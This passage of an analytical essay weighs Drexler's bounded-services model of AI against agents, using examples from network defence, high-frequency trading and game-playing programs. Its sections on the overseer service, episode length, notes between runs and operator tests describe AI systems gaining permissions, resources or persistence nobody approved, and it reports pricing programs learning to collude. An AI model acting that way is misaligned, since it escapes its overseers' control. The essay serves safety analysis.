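Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, allows for more persistence. He expects AI systems to benefit from keeping a model of the world, accumulating skills and maintaining their understanding from one context to the next. He denies that this requires a lasting self with a drive to survive, since many copies can share what each has learned. In a footnote, however, he warns that economic pressures on AI systems and companies could produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He thinks design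 and governance can address this risk, but the warning is close to Gwern's view that competition will produce agents.

By January 2026 he had drawn the essays together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. There he argues that nobody needs agents with open-ended goals, noting that human institutions send spacecraft to the Moon without any single agent controlling the whole effort. But this example doesn't involve an opponent trying to stop the effort, so it doesn't show that his claim holds in adversarial settings.

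He also argues that rivals have a reason to compete less fiercely. If AI could increase total resources a thousandfold, getting a larger share would matter less than making sure the increase happened. He assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm. A side that keeps half of the total would then gain ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the increase, while raising its share from 50% to 90% would add only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. He grants that this does not make anyone secure, and he relies on prepared defences for security. The argument also does not show which kind of system would win if the rivals fought anyway.

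### What the argument depends on

Drexler's argument requires that people can separate tactical choices from strategic ones. Many fast choices can add up to a strategy that nobody approved. For example, a trading program that sells a little every second, always within its limits, could take its owner out of a market by the afternoon. If firms can set limits that prevent this and still match less restricted rivals, the separation works in trading. It may be harder to maintain in war, where a single exchange of fire can commit a country to a strategy its leaders never chose.

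The case for bounded services also requires that surprises too fast for human strategists to handle are rare. Competitive games can test part of this premise, because an opponent can study a fixed strategy for as long as they like and look for moves its developers never considered. If such searches often succeed, surprises may seem rare only because nobody has looked for them yet.

Defenders also need time to prepare, because every fast response in the pipeline depends on slower work done beforehand, such as writing policies and testing detectors. If they usually have months between discovering a weakness and facing an attack on it, people and services can do most of that work in advance. If they have only hours, they will need new defences during the attack, and overnight development may be too slow.

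## Whether a pipeline that competes well is still a set of services

The pipeline that met the 3 a.m. intruder worked better once its services shared a record of the night's events. It would have worked better still if it could have decided for itself to check where the backup was going. Each change makes the pipeline a little more like an agent. Some critics of the services model expect this pattern to hold generally, so that any pipeline good enough to match an agent would already be one. If they are right, competition would produce agents even if Drexler is also right that services can compete.

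Ngo argues in *Comments on CAIS* that as services become more powerful, it gets harder to ensure they are safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Suppose the company runs 20 weak detectors. There are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three whose evidence might matter only in combination, and the staff can't write a rule for each. They could have one service that understands the whole network combine the evidence, but that service would also be well equipped to break into the network.

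Drexler would answer, as he does with translators, that more knowledge can make a service better at its job without giving it a goal.

Four years after Drexler's 2019 report, the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. He still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. Foundation models make services easier to combine, since the same model can read a log, write a rule and explain both to a manager. They also give each service far more ability than its job requires, so the company has to rely on limits on what the service may see and do.

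### The service that directs the others

When a new kind of job comes up, something has to choose which services to use. Ngo argues that this takes a broad understanding of the world, and that an overseer service trained to do it could be dangerous because, if it pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal. He accepts that developers can keep many services focused on short tasks, but doubts they can do so with the overseer, which would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

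An episode is the period over which training adds up a system's score, and its length affects which actions raise that score. Suppose an overseer could spend an hour obtaining wider permissions that would then save it two minutes every night. The hour is wasted if the score covers one night, but if it covers a year, the overseer recovers the hour after a month, and training will tend to favour an overseer that obtains the permissions. Drexler's argument that bounded tasks give a system no reason to gather resources therefore gets weaker as episodes get longer.

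Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well a system divided this way competes. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* similarly divides the work, keeping planning, criticism and execution separate. If developers score the planner only on tonight's plan, they don't reward it for requesting permissions that would help next month. But the company then misses useful permissions unless a critic or a manager suggests them.

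One commenter objected that Drexler's design could go wrong as a whole even if each agent mostly behaved well, because there would be immense pressure to get larger budgets. Another replied that an agent giving deceptive answers would leave a record, and that people would stop using it once they caught it. This seems to protect better against lying than against budget growth, since a service can request more money without deceiving anyone.

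Ngo also expects people to drop out of the system. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on how another carries it out, the company no longer needs her. The separate AIs would then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

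Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations and changes 20, making ten better and ten worse by about the same amount. Her approvals take time without improving the results, so a rival without them would do just as well and move faster. But she can also decide that the company should spend less on catching intruders and more on backups, and her record on the 1,000 recommendations doesn't measure how useful that is. The company could drop her approvals and still let her set the goal. The merged system gets an open-ended goal only if its owners give it one, though they may do so to avoid the work of choosing narrower ones.

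### Long plans in short runs

Drexler's safest examples learn during development and then run as fixed functions that finish each job and stop. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, objected that people usually worry about systems that learn or plan while in use. Some training methods produce systems that keep learning after training. Shah added that even a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could do its own planning if it had access to external memory.

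For example, the company might limit each run of its network monitor to one minute, which allows 1,440 runs a day. If each run can leave a note for the next, the monitor can follow a plan for six months. The time limit does little to restrict the plan unless the company also limits what goes into the notes.

In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey also found that the goals of some narrow software are harder to classify because it has to remember things. Software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state clearly has a narrow goal, unlike an agent designed to maximise a company's share price. He was unsure about the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, whose designers have some incentive to include goals that reach well into the future, so that the assistants adapt better to each customer. Even so, he had a strong intuition that machine-learning developers could agree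 on how to classify the cases that matter.

A commenter on Drexler's open-agency essay suggested running AI systems in sessions of limited length and clearing any short-term data they no longer need. A patient intruder makes it hard to know which data a defence will still need. In the earlier example, the pipeline limited the backup traffic at 3:11 only because it had stored the first alarm. Clearing that alarm at 3:05 would have seemed reasonable, because the pipeline had already locked the account.

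### What Drexler denies and what he concedes

Drexler denies that a collection of agents must itself be an agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it gives each outcome a score and maximises the expected score. Drexler accepts that single services can easily meet these conditions, but he points out that there is no standard way to combine the scores of several agents, and that a system of rational agents need not maximise anything.

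Voting gives a simple example. Suppose three services rank the possible responses to an alarm, and the pipeline follows the majority:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lock the account | Limit traffic | Wait |
| B | Limit traffic | Wait | Lock the account |
| C | Wait | Lock the account | Limit traffic |

Two of the three prefer locking to limiting, two prefer limiting to waiting, and two prefer waiting to locking. No set of scores can produce these choices, because locking would have to score higher than limiting, limiting higher than waiting, and waiting higher than locking.

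An intruder could exploit this. Locking beats limiting but loses to waiting, so an intruder who can get the pipeline to compare locking with limiting first can make it wait. After a few losses, the company would probably let one service make the final decision or score every response on the same scale. Either change would make the pipeline behave more like a single agent. Drexler's argument shows that a set of services need not act as one agent, but it may have to act more like one to beat an opponent.

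Drexler also concedes that services could combine to produce any agent behaviour, up to that of a unitary AGI. He considers it a real concern that agents could emerge from services unintentionally, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones. He expects harmful interactions among some services to be routine, though he thinks researchers will be familiar with them by then. Because no sharp line separates agents from other systems, he wants research on how to design stable and transparent services and on how coupled services might start to behave like agents. He is therefore close to Ngo on whether a pipeline can become an agent, and they disagree more about how often competition will make it happen.

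### From a detector to an agent

A detector that scores one login at a time and keeps no record would not count as an agent to anyone in this debate. The company could improve it in steps, and the positions of Drexler and his critics suggest roughly at which step each would start to call it an agent.

Suppose the company first gives the detector a memory of the past 30 days. An intruder who copies 50 megabytes a night never sets off an alarm that requires one gigabyte in a night, but the detector can now notice the month's total of 1.5 gigabytes. The memory also means that staff can no longer check a score by entering the same login again. They need the whole record, and an intruder who can edit the record can change the score. McCluskey would find this version harder to classify, but Drexler and Ngo would probably still call it a service.

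The company then lets the detector retrain itself every night, so the version in use is no longer the one the staff tested. If the detector flags anything more than 10% above the past week's average, an intruder who copies 2% more each night can double the nightly amount in 35 nights without setting off an alarm. Shah's concern applies from this point because the detector now learns while in use. The central updates that Drexler prefers would keep the detector a service but bring back some of the delay.

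Next, the staff ask the detector to find out whether anyone has broken in, instead of telling it what to score. It decides whether to search the mail logs, watch the backup server or plant a decoy file. That makes it a goal-directed agent, and Ngo would recognise it as a small version of his overseer. Drexler could agree and still accept it, since his model allows agents with bounded tasks. Ten possible actions make 100,000 sequences of five steps, so the staff can't approve every plan in advance and have to control which systems the detector may access instead.

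A budget of $500 a night would let the agent buy extra computing or call an outside expert. Time and budget limits help keep tasks bounded in Drexler's open-agency model, so he could accept this too. The staff would give up control of each purchase but keep control of the total, provided that unspent money expires every morning. If it carries over, the agent would have $15,000 after a month without spending, which may be enough to buy things the staff never considered.

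Finally, the company lets the agent acquire resources by renting more machines, obtaining wider permissions and raising money to pay for them. The staff no longer know the limits on what it could spend or damage. Drexler might still call it a bounded agent if its task is to remove one intruder by morning, though its powers would be dangerously broad. But if it must keep all intruders out indefinitely, it is the kind of agent he considers unnecessary.

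Competition gives the company a clear reason to add memory, retraining and a choice of sub-tasks, because each helps it catch intruders it would otherwise miss. The company has less reason to let the agent acquire resources, since the network is limited in size and a manager can raise the budget during a serious attack. In this example, a competitive pipeline becomes an agent, but it doesn't need an open-ended goal. Letting the agent acquire resources would be more tempting in trading or war, where extra resources can directly produce further gains.

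### Tests an operator could run

Knowing that a system is called an "agent" is little help in judging its risk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Its example is OpenAI's Operator, which can use a web browser to compare and buy products. Operator chooses its own steps, but buying a product is a bounded task with an obvious end. How much it could do beyond that depends partly on its payment limits and the accounts it can access.

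*Decomposing Agency* divides agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the ability to carry out plans. People already separate these, as when a company with its own goals buys plans from management consultants. An operator can likewise test a pipeline's properties separately without deciding whether it is an agent.

One test is whether the staff can change the objective. They could time how long every service takes to comply after they tell the pipeline, in the middle of a job, to stop watching the backup server. Drexler expects such changes to be easy in an open agency, because its planning models take their goals from prompts. But a commenter on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts, and their goals can be very hard to change. Even if the planner switches to the new goal, services it started earlier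 may continue with the old one, so the staff have to test the whole pipeline.

The staff can also check whether the system stops when the task ends. After closing a case, they would look for programs still running, jobs scheduled for later and passwords left in storage. It would be acceptable for the system to keep a record the staff have approved, but not to schedule a search nobody requested.

The staff would compare the system's permissions, accounts and spending limits before and after each run to find out whether it can expand its own access or resources. Any increase that no person approved counts as a failure. They could also leave an administrator's password in a test copy of the network and see whether the system uses it.

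The last test is whether people can inspect each hand-off between services. Someone who reads the messages should be able to predict what the next service will do. Drexler says that the components carrying out a plan must be able to interpret it, but adds caveats about whether people can interpret it. McCluskey worries in *Drexler on AI Risk* that AI will build systems faster if their protocols are less transparent, so a company in a hurry may have to choose between speed and hand-offs that people can inspect. There may also be too many messages for the staff to read. If they read a random 1%, they have about a 95% chance of missing an instruction that appears five times. They will need other services to read the rest, and some way to check those services.

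A pipeline might pass all of these tests under normal conditions and fail during an attack, when wider permissions would help it most. The staff would therefore need to repeat the tests during simulated intrusions, including some that the pipeline can't stop with its existing permissions.

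## Algorithmic trading and what its speed requires

Computers now handle almost all trading in shares, futures and currencies. In the 1990s, people still did much of it on trading floors. Gwern and Drexler both accept that high-frequency trading is too fast for people to approve. It is less clear whether the firms that do it also need systems that make long-term plans or pursue money without limit.

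### From a price to an order

Suppose a high-frequency firm trades shares in a London company, and the share price usually follows a stock index. The firm receives one data feed with every change in the share price and another with the price of index futures, which are contracts that settle against the index at a later date. When the futures price jumps, the firm's model estimates that the share is now worth £10.05. Somebody is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.00, so the firm's program sends an order to buy them.

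Before the order leaves, a separate check compares it with limits on price, size and the firm's total holdings. If losses pass a set amount, a kill switch cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones. After the market closes, researchers compare the model's estimates with actual price movements and revise the model for the next day.

| Part of the firm | Autonomy | Persistence | Open-ended goal |
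|---|---|---|---|
| Price model | Yes | Little; it keeps recent prices | No |
| Order program | Yes | Some; it keeps track of the day's holdings | No |
| Limits and kill switch | Yes | Little; they add up holdings and losses | No |
| Researchers | Not applicable; they are people | Yes; they carry lessons from day to day | No; they improve particular models |
| Owners | Not applicable; they are people | Yes | Yes, within the law |

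The owners may want as much money as possible, but the order program needs only an estimate of one price and a rule for when to trade. This design is close to McCluskey's suggestion that developers finish the learning and strategy before trading starts. It works if the model stays useful until the researchers can revise it, and how long the model stays useful depends on how fast rivals change.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

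Several firms will notice the cheap shares at £10.00 at about the same time and try to buy them, while the seller tries to withdraw the offer. Whoever reaches the exchange first succeeds. Economists call it latency arbitrage when a firm profits by reacting first to information that everyone can see.

Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

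The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

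These races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that racing costs other traders about half a basis point, or £50 on every £1 million they trade, and that ending it would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from the UK data, they put the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, though other definitions of a race give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

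Firms have responded with microwave links, computers next to the exchange, and trading programs built into hardware. These programs need autonomy, but a program with 10 microseconds to act can do very little planning, so competition at this speed favours simple programs that people prepare in advance. Such programs are close to the fixed functions Drexler recommends.

### How market rules set the reward for speed

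The races depend on a rule that exchanges could change. Budish, Cramton and Shim point out in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. Even if ten firms see the news at the same moment and use identical equipment, one order has to come first, and its sender takes the profit. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a little more speed.

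They propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. In the example above, the first firm to reach the exchange gains 5p on each of 1,000 shares, or £50. In a batch auction, the firms would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards £10.05 and leaving most of the £50 with the seller. The seller would also have until the auction to withdraw the offer.

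If auctions were held every tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds), a lead of 10 microseconds would matter only when news arrived in roughly the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. Traders would still need autonomous programs, because nobody can approve an order in a tenth of a second, but they would gain far less from being a microsecond faster. Hourly auctions would leave time for approval, though investors would have to wait longer to trade. The need for autonomy in trading therefore depends partly on rules that an authority can change, whereas a company defending its network has no comparable authority to slow down an intruder on its behalf.

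In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Budish and colleagues also argue that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting in the market to absorb a sudden sale.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

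At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that factored in price and time.

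The volume rule could make the program sell faster even when there were no new buyers. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program will sell 2,700. According to the CFTC and SEC report, high-frequency firms bought some of the first contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their holdings. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings.

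At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs that market, credits the pause with starting the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' timeline supports the claim.

Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so people could check whether the prices were real. Some firms went back to manual trading, but their staff couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Each firm's standing policy of pausing for a human check was sensible, but the policies did harm when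 many firms followed them at once.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts about the regulators' account of "hot potato" trading, in which fast firms passed contracts to one another. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified high-frequency accounts from their behaviour on the three days before the crash and followed them through it. They found that the relation between these traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same as prices fell, while the relation changed for slower market makers. Together the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

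This counts against the claim that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently. Their usual behaviour could still have done harm, because selling 2,000 contracts does more damage when hardly anyone is buying. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that on the three earlier days these traders placed about 58% of the orders that bought the last contracts available before a price rise, compared with 34% of such buying overall, a pattern that fits latency arbitrage. The regulators had drawn on an early version of the paper, so its evidence and the official account aren't fully independent.

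The mutual fund's program acted autonomously, with a goal that ended once it had sold 75,000 contracts. It disrupted the market without any long-term plan, and a fixed rule that paused trading for five seconds helped more during the crash than any clever response.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

Knight Capital shows what happens without such a rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. Old code on that server was no longer linked to the counter that signalled when an order was complete. On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders activated the old code, which kept sending new orders to the market and produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

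Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $460 million, or roughly $10.2 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where these positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the combined position of $6.65 billion grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the final position. At the same percentage loss, a working $2 million limit would have cut the loss by more than 99.9%, to about $140,000. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

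The actual loss under a limit might have been somewhat higher if orders already sent had still been filled. It might have been lower because Knight's trading moved prices against it, and building smaller positions would have moved them less. A $2 million limit might also have interrupted legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources.

People could have prevented the loss. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that couldn't stop orders and didn't display the limits. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. A system that understood what customers had asked for might have caught the mistake, but simply comparing the orders entering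 and leaving the router would also have caught it. The SEC says Knight had no such check.

### What regulators require

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that referred only to "processes", without certifying that the controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

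European Union rules in force since 2018 also require firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Exchanges add their own limits, such as the one that paused trading in the E-Mini. After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too far. They first applied to companies in the S&P 500.

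All these controls are designed for programs that can act without approval, and they let people set the limits beforehand. They work well against a program that sends far too many orders but are less useful against one that stays within every limit while following a strategy nobody intended.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Emilio Calvano and three other economists gave an example of such a strategy in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated firms that sold similar products and set prices over many rounds. Each firm's pricing program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program estimated the long-run profit from each price it could set, given the previous round's prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the result. The programs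 could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The pricing programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. Their profits typically ended up 70 to 90% of the way from what competing firms would earn to what a monopoly would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

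Learning to do this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need over 1,300 years for 500,000 rounds, but a program that acted ten times a second would need about 14 hours. Real rivals and customers also change, while the simulated market mostly stayed the same.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulation, several Q-learning traders know something about an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink. By trading less, they can keep the price favourable for longer and earn more in total.

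The trading programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they could treat an unusual price as a sign that one of them had traded too heavily, and respond by trading heavily themselves for a while. When there was more random trading, they held back because they all made the same learning error. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to stop making such trades, even if they would have been profitable on average. In both cases the programs earned more than competition would have allowed, and prices carried less information about the asset's value.

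Collusion of the first kind depends on memory and on an objective that counts future profits. A program that judged each round separately would have no reason to give up a gain today. McCluskey similarly proposes scoring a trading program only on its next number. These simulations are therefore some evidence that competition among a few traders can reward persistence and longer-term goals. But the programs could only choose a price or the size of a trade, whereas Drexler's money-maximiser is free to crash a power grid. Collusion among a fixed set of simulated traders may also break down in a real market, where a newcomer can profit by competing.

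### Language models with trading accounts

In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models chose their own trades and could use borrowed money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost about 30% to 63%.

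Luck could easily explain who won. Suppose each account's value typically moved by 10% a day, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bought with borrowed money. Over 17 days, chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of about 41%. The best of six traders with no skill and no costs would then gain more than 22% in over 80% of such contests. Each model also traded only one account for one short period, so the contest couldn't show whether Qwen would win again.

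*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days on US shares and prediction markets, and found that models that scored higher on a general chatbot ranking did not necessarily trade better. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on historical share prices from after their training, and found that most struggled to beat buying and holding the shares. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what current ones can do.

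Even 50 days is a short test. Suppose a skilled trader's average yearly lead over the market is one standard deviation of its yearly results. That lead would take about four years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After 50 days, the expected lead would be less than half a standard error.

High-frequency firms can learn much sooner whether a program works. Aquilina and colleagues mention that the head of Virtu, one such firm, said 51 to 52% of its trades make money. At 51%, a firm needs about 10,000 independent trades to reach the same threshold, and the FTSE 100 had more than 50,000 races a day. Frequent results make it easier to build a bounded service and test each change to it. None of the trials with language models compared an agent with a set of bounded services that had the same data and money, so they provide little evidence about which design would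 perform better.

### What fast and slow trading reward

High-frequency trading rewards autonomy very strongly. It also rewards some persistence, because a program must remember what it holds and somebody has to carry each day's lessons into the next version. People can do the latter between sessions if the model stays useful that long. We lack evidence that an open-ended goal helps, and the contest limits what such a goal could achieve. By Aquilina and colleagues' estimate, a firm that won every race in the UK would collect about £60 million a year, and investing the profits wouldn't create more races to win. The owners might put the money into other businesses, but the trading program doesn't have to make that choice.

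Slower, discretionary investing, in which people use their judgement to choose what to buy, has much less need for autonomy. An investor who plans to hold shares for five years can usually accept an overnight delay in buying them. If analysts spend 160 hours studying a company, an hour of review by a manager adds less than 1% to the decision time, so by the Amdahl calculation, removing the manager would save little time.

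Persistence matters more in slow investing, since the investor has to remember why she bought a company and notice when the reason no longer holds. She also has more ways to make money, such as buying enough shares to replace the management, lobbying for a new law or starting a rival company. An AI system told only to "make money" could look for opportunities across all of these, including ones its owner would never have thought to request. Slow investing therefore gives an open-ended goal more chances to be useful than fast trading does, but it also gives people time to reject the plan.

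## Superhuman game play, fixed strategies and the cost of being predictable

A service that runs as a fixed function, such as a trading program that stays the same from day to day, gives its rivals time to study it. But game theory shows that in some contests a player can publish a fixed strategy in full and lose nothing by it, so a system in those contests doesn't have to keep changing to compete.

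### Why a fixed strategy can be safe

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Anna if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. If Anna always plays heads and Ben knows it, he plays tails and wins every round.

Now suppose Anna plays heads with probability p. If Ben plays tails, he wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so he averages 2p − 1 per round. If he plays heads, he averages 1 − 2p. Knowing p, he picks the option with the higher average and gets |2p − 1| per round. At p = 0.6 he averages 0.2 per round, or 20 over 100 rounds. At p = 0.5 he averages 0 whatever he plays, so knowing Anna's strategy doesn't help him.

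A strategy that chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. Let A be the table of Anna's winnings for each pair of choices, x the probabilities she uses and y the probabilities Ben uses. Her average winnings are then xᵀAy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that for any finite game of this kind

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

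The left side is the most Anna can guarantee herself if she has to reveal her probabilities first. The right side is the least Ben can hold her to if he has to reveal his first. Since the two are equal, a player who has chosen the best probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. Game theorists call this number the value of the game, and in matching pennies it is zero.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent wins against it on average. Playing heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2, and playing it half the time has none. A player with zero exploitability will still lose some rounds, but no opponent, however intelligent or well informed, can average more than the value of the game.

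The same reasoning applies to guarding things. A museum has one night guard and two rooms, with contents worth 3 and 1. A thief enters one room and takes everything in it unless the guard is there. If the guard always stays in the first room, the thief goes to the second and takes 1. If the guard is in the first room with probability q, the thief averages 3(1 − q) from the first room and q from the second. These are equal at q = 3/4, where the thief averages 0.75 from either room. The museum therefore loses less on average when the guard spends a quarter of the time in the second room than when the guard always stays in the first.

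The museum can announce this policy, as long as nobody knows where the guard will be tonight. A fixed rota that sends him to the second room every fourth night puts him in each room the right share of the time, but a thief who knows the rota will wait for the fourth night and take 3.

The announced policy is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of predictable thieves. If some thieves always chose the second room, perhaps because it is nearer the exit, a guard who noticed could stand there every night and lose nothing, while the policy would still lose 0.75 per attempt. But a clever thief could deliberately keep choosing the second room, wait for the guard to move there, and then empty the first.

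### Random patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this method in 2007. A system called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) chooses at random where they set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog patrols visit. *Human-Agent Decision-making* lists similar systems that schedule US air marshals and coast guard patrols.

ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the usual assumption is that the attacker observes the defender's probabilities and then picks the best target. This is cautious, because many attackers won't have watched long enough to learn the probabilities.

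*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they adopted ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years. But attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could measure whether ARMOR prevented any, and seizures can rise for other reasons. The airport's experience does show that police can use such a policy for years. ARMOR is a bounded service that produces a schedule for people to carry out.

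The company with the 3 a.m. intruder could check its backups in the same way. If an engineer inspects the backup every Sunday, an intruder who knows this will copy nothing on Sundays. If the pipeline instead picks nights at random, with a one-in-ten chance each night, an intruder who copies files on 20 nights has about a 12% chance of missing every inspection (0.9 to the power of 20).

Randomness makes a system harder to inspect, because staff can no longer predict each action from the messages between services. They can still check how often each action happens. Over 1,000 nights, the museum's guard should be in the first room about 750 times, and the count should fall between 723 and 777 about 95% of the time.

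### How the programs play

Two lines of algebra are enough to find the museum's best strategy. Nobody can write down the best strategy for chess, Go or poker, so developers train a program to approximate it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the search follows the most promising moves several steps ahead to correct the network's first suggestion. In practice games, the network learns to predict what the search will choose and who will win. In a match, a developer can leave the network fixed and stop the search when a move is due. ELF OpenGo, a similar Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

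In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. The best move is still the best even if the opponent predicts it. In poker, betting only with good cards would reveal when a player has them, so a player has to bluff some of the time.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus to play no-limit Texas hold'em against one opponent, a game with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Before the match, the program computed a "blueprint", a mixed strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as the same. In the third of the four betting rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It chose this strategy so that, by its estimate, the opponent would do no better than against the blueprint, whatever cards she held.

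In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialist professionals over 20 days. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it won $1,766,250 in chips, or about $15 a hand. If each hand is independent, two equally good sides would produce such a result by luck about once in 5,000 matches.

Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, also searched during play and reached superhuman level at poker with more than two players. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019 using its trained network, without searching during play.

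All four programs act without anyone's approval. They keep track of the game in progress, and none has a goal beyond winning it. They are strong evidence that skill against an opponent doesn't require an open-ended goal, although such a goal would give a program no advantage in a game.

### Libratus's overnight repairs

In the early betting rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in its blueprint. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the right reply to $150 may be quite different from the right reply to $100 or $200. The professionals could look for sizes that the blueprint handled badly and use them repeatedly.

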